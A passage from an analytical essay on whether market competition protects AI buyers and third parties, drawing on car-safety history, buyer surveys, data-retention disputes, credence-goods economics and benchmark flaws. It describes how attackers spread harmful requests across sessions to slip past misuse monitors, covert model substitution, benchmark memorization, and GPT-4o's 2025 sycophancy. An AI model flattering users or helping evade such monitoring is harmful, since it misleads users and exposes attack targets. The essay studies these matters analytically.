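Death rates support the argument less clearly. Between 1975 and 1997 the American pedestrian death rate fell by 41%, to 2.3 per 100,000 people, without any federal rule on soft car fronts. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by only about 15%. More sidewalks, playgrounds away from traffic and less walking may all have contributed to the drop in pedestrian deaths, so these totals alone don't show that the market protected pedestrians better than it protected car buyers.

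The trends then reversed. Pedestrian deaths rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to 7,522 in 2022 (the 2022 figure is from Auto Dealer Today's *Proposed Rule Aimed to Cut Pedestrian Deaths*). Over the same years, deaths of people in cars and light trucks rose by less than a tenth, from roughly 23,000 to 25,000. Pedestrian deaths have since fallen a little, to 7,080 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*.

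Larger vehicles explain some of the rise in pedestrian deaths, but probably only about a tenth. EURweb's *America's Bigger Trucks, SUVs Are Making Streets Deadlier for Pedestrians* summarizes a 2026 investigation by *The New York Times* and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. It estimated that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians would have died each year if vehicles had stayed close to their size of 25 years ago. Annual pedestrian deaths have risen by about 3,000 since 2009.

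Other causes must therefore matter more. Wide, fast suburban roads with few crossings are deadly, and speed makes any vehicle more dangerous, but most of those roads existed before 2009. Smartphones spread at about the time the increase began, but they also spread in Europe, where pedestrian deaths kept falling. Most of the American increase came after dark, which is hard to attribute to hoods, since they are just as hard in daylight. Perhaps phones are more dangerous on fast, unlit roads than elsewhere. Nobody has settled how much each cause contributed.

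NHTSA estimates that the proposed head protection standard would save 67 lives a year, or about 1% of recent pedestrian deaths. It would apply to a minority of designs and to one kind of injury. The slow American response is evidence that pedestrians had little influence over car design, but it doesn't explain most of their deaths.

### Heavier and taller vehicles

Seat belts protect a vehicle's occupants without endangering pedestrians, but extra weight protects occupants by transferring some of the danger to whomever they hit. In a 2014 paper, *Pounds That Kill*, the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer measured this effect using police records of collisions in eight American states. They compared crashes in which the struck vehicles weighed the same but the striking vehicles had different weights. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) heavier raised the risk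 of death by 40 to 50%.

People who choose heavy vehicles might also drive more aggressively, which would make weight look more dangerous than it is. Anderson and Auffhammer used three different statistical methods to address such problems and got similar answers. They estimate that drivers impose a total of $136 billion a year in accident costs on others, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents per gallon of petrol.

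In the model of market share, a car's weight has a negative e because it protects the buyer but harms outsiders. A protection that is worth $5 a quarter to the buyer, costs $2, and does $6 of damage to other people would have a selection coefficient of +0.03 at a price of $100. It would grow from half the market to 65% in five years, while society lost $3 per customer every quarter. Competition fails differently here than with the misuse filter, because it spreads a protection that society would be better off without.

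When the neighbours buy heavier vehicles, a driver in a small car faces more danger and so has a stronger reason to buy a heavy one too. Much of the safety advantage comes from being heavier than the other vehicle. That part disappears if every vehicle gains the same weight, but pedestrians are still hit by heavier vehicles. *Vehicle Safety Standards Archives*, from Streetsblog USA, a news site critical of car dependence, cites a 2025 study which found that vehicles over about 4,000 pounds were not much safer for their occupants. If so, some buyers are endangering others for little gain in their own safety. People also buy large vehicles for towing power and room for children, and EURweb notes that fuel-economy rules allowed manufacturers to build larger trucks and SUVs.

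Vehicle height also endangers pedestrians. A low car usually strikes an adult's legs first and tips the body onto the hood, whereas a tall, blunt front can strike the chest or head and push the person forward. In *The Effect of Front-End Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (2024), the economist Justin Tyndall matched American crash records to vehicle dimensions. After accounting for the circumstances of each crash, he found that each extra 10 cm of front-end height was associated with a 22% higher risk that the pedestrian would die. If that held across the range, an extra 20 cm would correspond to a risk almost 50% higher. He could not rule out the influence of unrecorded differences between crashes, such as exact speed. The estimate also covers only people who were hit, so it leaves out any additional collisions that happen because a driver can't see over the hood.

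Some AI protections could have similar side effects. A promise to keep no record of conversations protects a law firm's secrets but also helps a fraudster whose victims need those records to find him. The earlier worked example gave a data-retention guarantee an e of zero, which may have been too generous.

### Where AI differs

The comparison with AI holds best for the order of events. Occupant protection got advertising, ratings and laws decades before pedestrian protection did, at least in America. But even protection for buyers needed a lot of help. If AI follows the same course, reliability and data security may also not improve until someone measures them, and the first measurements may not cover risks to third parties.

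Nearly every driver is sometimes a pedestrian, so drivers benefit from rules that protect pedestrians. Consumer Reports, whose readers are largely car buyers, urged NHTSA to adopt the head protection rule. Those readers might still refuse to pay for a soft hood themselves, because a buyer's own hood protects only strangers, while a rule makes everyone else's hood safer for the buyer. Users of AI systems similarly benefit from rules against phishing, since they all receive email. They have less reason to identify with many other victims of AI misuse, such as a political dissident whom a foreign government tracks with an AI tool.

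Car crashes are also easy to see and trace. The police usually know which vehicle hit whom, and compulsory insurance often provides money for the victim. A victim of an AI-written scam may never learn which model wrote it, or that a model wrote it at all. Yet even with good crash records, the driver usually answered for a pedestrian's death, and the company that chose the height of the hood rarely paid. Tracing harm to a user therefore does little to change a product unless the seller bears some of the cost.

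Finally, carmakers take years to design a model, and their cars stay on the road for a decade or more. If a regulator requires soft hoods today, they will protect pedestrians long after political attention has moved elsewhere. An AI company can add a safeguard for all the customers of a hosted model in an afternoon, and can remove it as quickly. It can also keep the safeguard in Europe and switch it off in America, whereas varying the shape of a hood by region is expensive for a carmaker. Strict rules in one country may therefore protect third parties in other countries less reliably for AI than they did for cars, unless the safeguard is trained into the model and expensive to undo.

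## What business buyers pay for

Buyers don't always pay for features that protect them. Most people who bought a car in 1956, for example, turned down seat belts. Companies that buy AI systems may be more careful, because they employ lawyers and security staff to read contracts, and a leak of client data could cost them more than years of subscription fees.

### What buyers say they want

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,003 American managers who make or influence business decisions. They rated twelve factors that might lead them to keep or change an AI platform. At companies with 5,000 or more employees, 78% rated accuracy and quality very important. Security and the handling of private data got that rating from 75% of these managers, and meeting legal and compliance rules got it from 73%. Cost came only eighth at these companies, with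 52%, and last at those with 1,000 to 4,999 employees.

Among managers at the largest companies that had changed their AI set-up in the past year, 49% cited better quality or performance as a major reason for the change and 48% cited security, privacy or data governance, while 22% cited lower cost.

Morning Consult discusses five of the twelve factors (accuracy, security, compliance, cost and ease of use), and none is directly about harm to people outside the sale. Compliance comes closest, since a bank that checks whether a model obeys discrimination law is protecting loan applicants. But the bank does so because the law would otherwise punish it, so this criterion doesn't protect outsiders whom no such law covers.

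A manager can rate all twelve factors very important without giving anything up, so the ratings show that buyers want security but not how much they would pay for it. Security may also be a pass-or-fail requirement. In Morning Consult's *Enterprise AI for SMBs*, which covers smaller firms, 8.5% of respondents named a vendor's failure to pass a security review as an obstacle, while 18.2% named the need to rebuild existing systems. If most vendors pass, a company can care a great deal about security and still choose between them on other grounds, and a vendor gains little by exceeding the requirement.

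The low ranking of cost is the least believable result. In the same month, EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) found that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token prices. One chief executive quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Perhaps companies choose which vendors to consider based on quality and security, then decide how much to buy based on cost.

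An older survey put price much higher. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked organizations why they moved to a new model. Security and safety led with 46%, but price was close behind at 44%, and performance had 42%, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2024) quotes. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend.

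Executives can also be wrong about what they would do. eCommerceNews' *Zapier survey warns of AI vendor lock-in in enterprises* (2026) reports that 89% of 542 American executives believed they could change AI vendors within a month. Among those who had tried, 58% said the move failed or took far more effort than they expected. Zapier sells software for connecting other companies' products, so it has an interest in this finding. But if the finding is even roughly right, many buyers will put up with a vendor they would not choose again.

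Purchase records would be better evidence than any of these surveys. The corporate card company Ramp publishes data on which AI vendors businesses pay, but a payment doesn't show which promise in the contract persuaded the buyer. Vendors also bundle their promises into business-tier plans, so few promises have a separate price.

### What the contracts promise

Vendors compete on much the same promises. OpenAI tells business customers that it doesn't train its models on their data by default, and that they own their inputs and outputs where the law allows. Consumers get weaker protection, since they have to change a setting to stop OpenAI from training on their chats.

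Under zero data retention, the vendor processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. Vendors usually reserve this for approved business customers who connect their own software to the model.

AI vendors adopted audit reports and uptime commitments from the older business of renting out software. For a typical audit report, outside accountants spend months checking whether a vendor follows its own security procedures, which helps customers who can't inspect the vendor themselves. An uptime commitment of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the vendor exceeds that, it usually owes the customer a credit on the bill, which may be far less than the customer lost.

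Copyright indemnities spread quickly. Adobe offered one in June 2023 to business customers of Firefly, its image generator. Microsoft followed in September, Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Competition should spread a protection like this, which buyers value and can read in a contract. The promise was also cheap to make, because rights-holders have mostly sued the AI companies rather than their customers, and that probably helped it spread.

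Microsoft's copyright indemnity covers customers only if they leave certain content filters on and don't set out to infringe. Customers might want to switch off a filter that sometimes blocks harmless text, but the indemnity gives them a financial reason to keep it. Microsoft also wants the filter on, since it would pay the damages. The buyer's protection therefore helps protect third parties such as songwriters and novelists, but only because copyright holders can sue.

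### A deletion promise in court

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting records of its models' output. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the records as evidence. According to The Decoder, the Times and other publishers had accused OpenAI of destroying evidence through automatic deletion.

A court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats indefinitely, although the company had promised to erase them within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most API customers. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI hadn't stored their data. OpenAI did store ChatGPT Enterprise customers' conversations, but the court agreed to exclude them from the order.

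Willison (2025) thought at the time that the order was "a massive competitive disadvantage" and that paying API customers might leave. However, the order exempted most of the customers with the strictest requirements. The other customers learned that a vendor can promise in good faith to delete data and then be unable to do it.

OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that became public in October. OpenAI still had to hold much of what it had already saved, though not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million older conversations with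 identifying details removed. The lawsuit was still going in October 2026.

OpenAI was defending its users' privacy in the dispute, as it said, but the newspaper needed the same records to show that ChatGPT had copied its articles. Deleting them would have protected users but taken evidence from an outsider with a possible claim.

### Detecting misuse without keeping the data

The same conflict arose in June 2026 without a court's involvement. Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most capable model on general sale, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners. Business customers of either model had to accept 30-day retention of their prompts and the model's answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned companies that any zero-retention agreements they had negotiated would not apply to their use of these models.

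Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks consist of requests that each look harmless on their own. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage campaigns can also divide their work into ordinary-looking pieces. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A filter that examines each request without keeping it would probably miss the pattern.

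Retention mainly protects the targets of such attacks, who are outsiders, although it also helps customers whose accounts have been hijacked. The burden, however, fell on customers. A day after the launch, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Verge. This is better evidence than a survey answer because Microsoft gave up using a stronger model. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and the limit may have been a brief precaution.

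Many other companies, especially in regulated industries, also found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists their reasons: they would have had to rewrite contracts and tell all their customers that another company would hold their data, and some work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. So part of the demand for privacy comes from people who never bought the AI system, such as patients and bank customers. Their interests affect the purchase because the buyer is answerable to them under law and contracts, whereas the victims of a future cyberattack have no contract with the buyer.

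In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The company still called the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Its automated software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's own servers or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversations.

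Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with no data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) took the reversal as a sign that business customers were beginning to influence how AI companies design their safeguards. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 of them, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Those consultations must have started before September, so OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only cause.

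The public test version came out on 23 November. The customer keeps 30 days of conversations in its own cloud storage, and the cloud service periodically scans them with Anthropic's software. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert if the software finds a problem, but only the customer can see the conversations that triggered the alert.

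| Arrangement in late 2026 | Who holds the conversations | Who can read a flagged one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos models | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | The customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | The customer, who may share it with OpenAI |

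Default data retention still differs between the companies. On Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only what automated filters flag, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The new systems reduce the alignment tax without abandoning the monitoring. Anthropic charges nothing for its version and expects the extra storage fees to be trivial. Some banks that could not accept the earlier safeguard, whatever the price, could adopt the new version with little trouble, and outsiders kept much of their protection. The order of events is less reassuring, because for about twelve weeks Anthropic let eligible customers go without a safeguard that it had called essential in August. It kept the filters that check individual requests, but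 it says those can't catch the most sophisticated attacks.

The permanent arrangement also gives outsiders less protection. When a thief has stolen a customer's password, or an AI agent has started attacking other companies' computers, the customer wants to stop it and will probably investigate the alert. But if the customer's own managers ordered the attack, the alert goes to the people responsible. Anthropic also gets an alert, but must decide how to respond without seeing what happened. An attack spread across several customers' accounts may also be harder to spot when each customer's records are stored separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period its software examines at once, so it is hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

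It is unclear how many sales the original rule prevented. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions data retention as one cause of the slow growth, alongside unpopular models and a strong new model from OpenAI. No public figures separate the effects of these causes.

Zero-retention agreements have one exception that customers can't negotiate out of. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them. The law requires OpenAI and its American rivals to report such material, so none of them can win customers by promising not to report it.

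## Protections that buyers cannot check

A business that pays for zero data retention can't search the vendor's servers to check whether the vendor kept any data, so it relies on a contract, an audit report and the vendor's reputation. This weakens the argument that competition will lead vendors to protect buyers, because competition can reward a protection only if buyers can tell which products have it.

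### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards. For example, someone who has had her appendix out may never learn whether she needed the operation.

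*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that the term "credence goods" covers two kinds of ignorance. A car owner doesn't know which repair he needs, though he can tell afterwards whether the car runs. A shopper who wants dolphin-friendly tuna can't tell whether she got it. AI buyers have both problems. Few know whether a task needed the vendor's most expensive model, and a customer who wants its files deleted can't watch the vendor delete them.

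### How bad products drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Selling any car could benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $1,000. At $600, the averages fall to $300 and $450, and buyers again refuse. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

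Unlike the used-car owners in Akerlof's example, AI vendors choose how good their product is, but his broader point still applies. When buyers judge sellers by the average, most of the reward for better quality goes to the whole group rather than to the seller who paid for it. A vendor that spends millions on preventing leaks mostly improves the reputation of AI vendors in general.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated AI products. In each of ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without any information about quality, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. People kept using bad products, so the market didn't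 collapse as it does in Akerlof's model, which is a better outcome for the sellers of those products.

### Liability and verifiability

Dulleck and Kerschbamer had earlier worked out when sellers of credence goods would behave honestly. In their model, a customer has a problem that needs either a cheap fix or an expensive one, and only the seller knows which. Under liability, the seller must provide a fix that works. Under verifiability, the customer can see which fix he received, so the seller can't charge for the expensive one after providing the cheap one. In theory, either condition is enough. Verifiability is enough because sellers can set prices that earn them the same margin on both fixes, and customers can tell from those prices that the seller has no reason to choose the wrong one.

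Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter then ran an experiment in which 936 participants played customers and sellers for 16 rounds. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved.

| Rule | One anonymous seller per customer | Several identifiable sellers to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 96% |
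| Both | 81% | 93% |

Verifiability alone did not help. Sellers hardly ever set the same margin on both fixes, and when they did, they still sold the expensive fix to up to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one. Without either rule or competition, sellers gave an inadequate fix to 53% of the customers who needed the expensive one, and customers would have earned more by staying out of the market. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but didn't make sellers more honest. It did help when customers could also verify what they had received, but more than half of the possible gains were still lost. Even without either rule or competition, 27% of sellers provided the right fix in every round.

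Under liability alone, with no competition, sellers who provided the cheap fix still charged for the expensive one about 75% of the time. The experiment also probably overstates how well liability works, because its rules made it impossible to provide an inadequate fix. A real customer has to discover the failure and prove it in court, which is hardest for goods whose quality nobody can see. The experiment may also understate the effect of reputation, since customers knew only how a seller had treated them and couldn't read anyone else's reviews.

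### What a buyer can test

AI properties range from very easy to almost impossible to check. The table runs roughly from easy to hard.

| Property | What a buyer can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Send a request every minute and log the failures | Almost nothing |
| Factual accuracy | Have experts grade a sample of answers | Rare errors, and errors the experts share |
| Identity of the model | Compare answers with those of the advertised model | Occasional or subtle substitution |
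| Absence of data leaks | Read the contract and the audit report | Copies and leaks that nobody reports |
| Honesty in rare cases | Stage situations in which a lie would help finish the task | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
| Freedom from hidden defects | Hire specialists to search for them | Faults that only an unknown trigger sets off |

Flattery doesn't fit on this scale, because users can see it and often like it.

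Buyers cannot easily confirm even which model they are using. A provider can bill for one model and answer some requests with another. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy or a different company's model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that looks for answers the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. When a provider substituted 10% of answers, the test used 200 requests and detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each honest provider at most 7% of the time. Two earlier methods detected nothing under comparable conditions. The new test also detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

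The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to run this test. Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen, but customers can't get a copy of a closed one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users and outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface, while many verification methods assume deeper access. These tests measure how well an auditor could detect substitution, not how often it happens.

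Rare errors are hard to check for because a buyer's trial may turn up too few of them to show which product is better. Suppose one assistant makes a serious error in 1 task out of 1,000 and a rival in 1 out of 2,000. If a buyer tries each on 1,000 tasks and checks every answer perfectly, the worse product will show more errors only 47% of the time. The two will tie 35% of the time, often because neither made an error, and the better product will look worse 18% of the time.

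A common standard of evidence allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and demands an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of tasks needed for each product is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen standard. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, n is about 47,000. Checking 94,000 answers at five minutes each would take one person about four years, and the vendors would have replaced both models long before the end. If the checker misses half of the errors, the number of tasks doubles.

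A specialist can compare the two products with fewer tasks by choosing difficult ones. If both products fail ten times as often on difficult tasks, about 4,700 tasks per product are enough, provided that the product that does better on those also does better on ordinary ones. Large customers may run 47,000 tasks in a week anyway, but they still have to notice the errors.

### Competition for the appearance of safety

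The earlier market-share model assumed that buyers could recognize the value of the data-retention guarantee, which was worth $6 a quarter to them and cost $2. If buyers give the guarantee no credit because they can't check it, its selection coefficient becomes −0.02, and the product that offers it has 40% of the market after five years instead of 69%. The guarantee needs buyers to perceive at least a third of its value to break even.

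If buyers believe every promise, a rival can promise deletion, skip it and save the $2, and the honest product again falls to 40%. Competition rewards the protection that buyers perceive, so a real protection can erode even though it benefits the people who pay. Like a benefit to outsiders, the benefit to these buyers has no effect on the sale.

Public test scores meant to help buyers have misled people even about coding, perhaps the most closely watched AI skill. AI companies widely advertised their progress using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems that one of the company's models had often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test required a function name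 that wasn't in the instructions, so it rejected correct programs that used any other name.

OpenAI found that models from three companies, including OpenAI itself, had been trained on some of the test's problems or solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one official solution exactly. Buyers who compared scores were therefore partly comparing how much of the test each model had memorized.

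OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also adopted it, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* called the test a "clearer signal". In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI had judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken in an automated review, and experienced engineers put the figure at 34.1%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks, although some of the flaws made tasks too easy.

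OpenAI sells models that are ranked by these tests, so it isn't a neutral judge. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

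The scores still have some value despite these faults. A task that rejects correct answers lowers every model's score and may not change the ranking. Memorization is worse for buyers because it can favour one model over another. Coding is also relatively easy to grade because a computer can run the program, but a promise not to leak data can't be graded that way.

### Audits, certificates and warranties

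Repeat purchase is the cheapest remedy. *Regulating Product Communication* summarizes a standard argument that expensive advertising can signal quality, because only a seller whose customers return will recover the cost. The argument concerns experience goods, whose quality buyers learn through use. Dulleck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which reputation improved the supply of such goods, so repeat purchase should help with uptime and everyday accuracy. It does much less to prevent leaks that customers never hear about, because those customers will return anyway.

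A warranty comes closer to the liability that worked in the experiment. Akerlof lists guarantees among the institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, because they move the risk to the seller. A warranty is also evidence of quality, since a vendor that expects many failures would lose money by offering one. But to claim on it, the customer has to know that something failed and who caused it. That is easy when a service goes down or a copyright holder sues, but when a stolen client list turns up a year later, it may be impossible to show which supplier lost it.

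Incident disclosure could make rare errors visible by pooling experience. A hundred firms that each run 1,000 tasks run 100,000 in total, more than enough for the comparison above. The reports would need to include how much each product was used, or the most popular product would look the most dangerous. Voluntary reporting would also miss many incidents, as the public databases probably do now.

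Evidence from other markets favours compulsory disclosure. Erlei and colleagues review research showing that voluntary disclosure often fails. In theory it should work, because once the best sellers reveal their quality, buyers suspect the rest, and the next best have to reveal theirs. But while makers of healthy food label it, makers of unhealthy food often don't, whereas compulsory labels change what people buy. Hygiene grades for restaurants improved hygiene and sent customers to cleaner places. Public report cards for healthcare also influenced patients, but they gave providers a reason to avoid difficult cases. Most of this evidence comes from goods that are simpler than AI.

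In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid most bad systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad ones dominated the market. People who saw both measures still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A short label that people understand may therefore help buyers more than a long report.

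Independent auditors can inspect things that customers can't. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. An outside certifier checks how an organization manages AI, including whether it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. These checks are useful, but the certificate sets no limit on errors or leaks, so a company can have good procedures and still sell a model with a high error rate. The certificate also won't help buyers choose between major vendors once all of them have it.

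The usual objection to audits is that the audited company pays the auditor. A strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one, and customers who can't check the product may not be able to check the audit either. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from the issuers of mortgage securities and gave top grades to many that later failed. An auditor's reputation and the threat of lawsuits offer some protection. Buyers are safer when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor, such as a regulator, a group of customers, or an insurer that covers the losses. The American crash tests that gave car buyers useful information avoided this problem because the government ran them.

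### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are more hopeful about private remedies. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks is a major reason why large companies hesitate to adopt it, so anyone who can reduce that uncertainty has something to sell. They express this as

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return from an AI investment, σ(X) is how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a bank expects $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $4 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is then worth $8 million to the bank. If an audit halves the uncertainty, it is worth $9 million, so the bank would pay up to $1 million for the audit or for a vendor that already has one. (These figures are invented.)

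Tomei and colleagues describe four ways markets could turn this demand into pressure on AI companies: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. All four depend on standardized disclosure, because nobody can price a risk that each vendor describes differently. Companies with lower risks would then get cheaper capital and more contracts, and competitors would copy them.

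Procurement may be the most promising of these for buyers. The US military, with a budget of $916 billion, can demand tests that a small buyer such as a dentist's office can't, and suppliers often change their products to meet its standards. If a vendor sells the same model to everyone, smaller customers benefit too. Tomei and colleagues also point to NASA's Apollo programme, whose strict requirements forced contractors to build more reliable equipment. But NASA had unusually large budgets and its own engineers to check the work, and few AI buyers have either.

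The paper's example of auditing is the video-call company Zoom. After weaknesses in its encryption drew scrutiny early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group and improved its protections, including adding end-to-end encryption. The audit helped fix a fault that outsiders had already exposed, so the case is weaker evidence that audits find unsuspected faults, or that a company would pay for a strict audit without a scandal.

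Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and their formula suggests why. E(X) is the investor's private return, which excludes harm to other people unless someone makes the investor count it. With better information, a bank would pay for a system that loses less of its money, but it could also read an accurate report that a system harms other people and still buy it.

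## Protecting users from their own short-term preferences

People sometimes know what would be good for them and still choose something else, so better information can't protect buyers in every case. A novelist may generally want honest criticism of her manuscript but want praise for it tonight. Limits on sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model, protect the user. So do limits on emotional dependence and refusals to encourage delusions or self-harm. The user may still resent any of these constraints when it takes effect.

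### Present bias

When the novelist settles for praise, her later self bears the cost, which makes it an internality. Economists explain such choices by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. David Laibson popularized the usual formula in the 1990s:

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is what a choice is worth to someone now, u₁, u₂ and so on are what it is worth in later periods, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to everything later. (The full version also discounts each later period by its distance, which matters little over a few weeks.)

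Suppose that each quarter, flattering feedback gives the novelist $5 worth of pleasure when she reads it and nothing afterwards. Candid feedback is worth $2 to her at the time and $5 later, because the book improves. Candour is worth more in total, but if her β is 0.5, she values it at 2 + 0.5 × 5 = $4.50 when she is about to read the feedback, so she picks flattery. If she had chosen a week earlier, all the benefits of both options would have been in the future. β would have reduced their values by the same proportion, and she would have picked candour.

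A thumbs-up clicked straight after an answer mostly records how the answer felt, so training a product on those clicks gives the future almost no weight, even less than the user gives it. A user with a present-bias parameter β of 0.8 would choose candour, which she values at $6, over flattery, which she values at $5, but a model trained on her clicks would still learn to flatter her.

The table applies the earlier market model to these invented figures. A candid product and a flattering one each cost $100 a quarter and start with half the market.

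| Weight that buyers give to the later benefit | Value of flattery | Value of candour | Candid product's share after 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, as on reflection | $5 | $7 | 60% |
| Half (β = 0.5) | $5 | $4.50 | 47.5% |
| None, as in an instant rating | $5 | $2 | 35% |

Candour breaks even at β = 0.6. Below that, competition removes it even though it is worth more to the buyer than it costs and the buyer fully understands the product.

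### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

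OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

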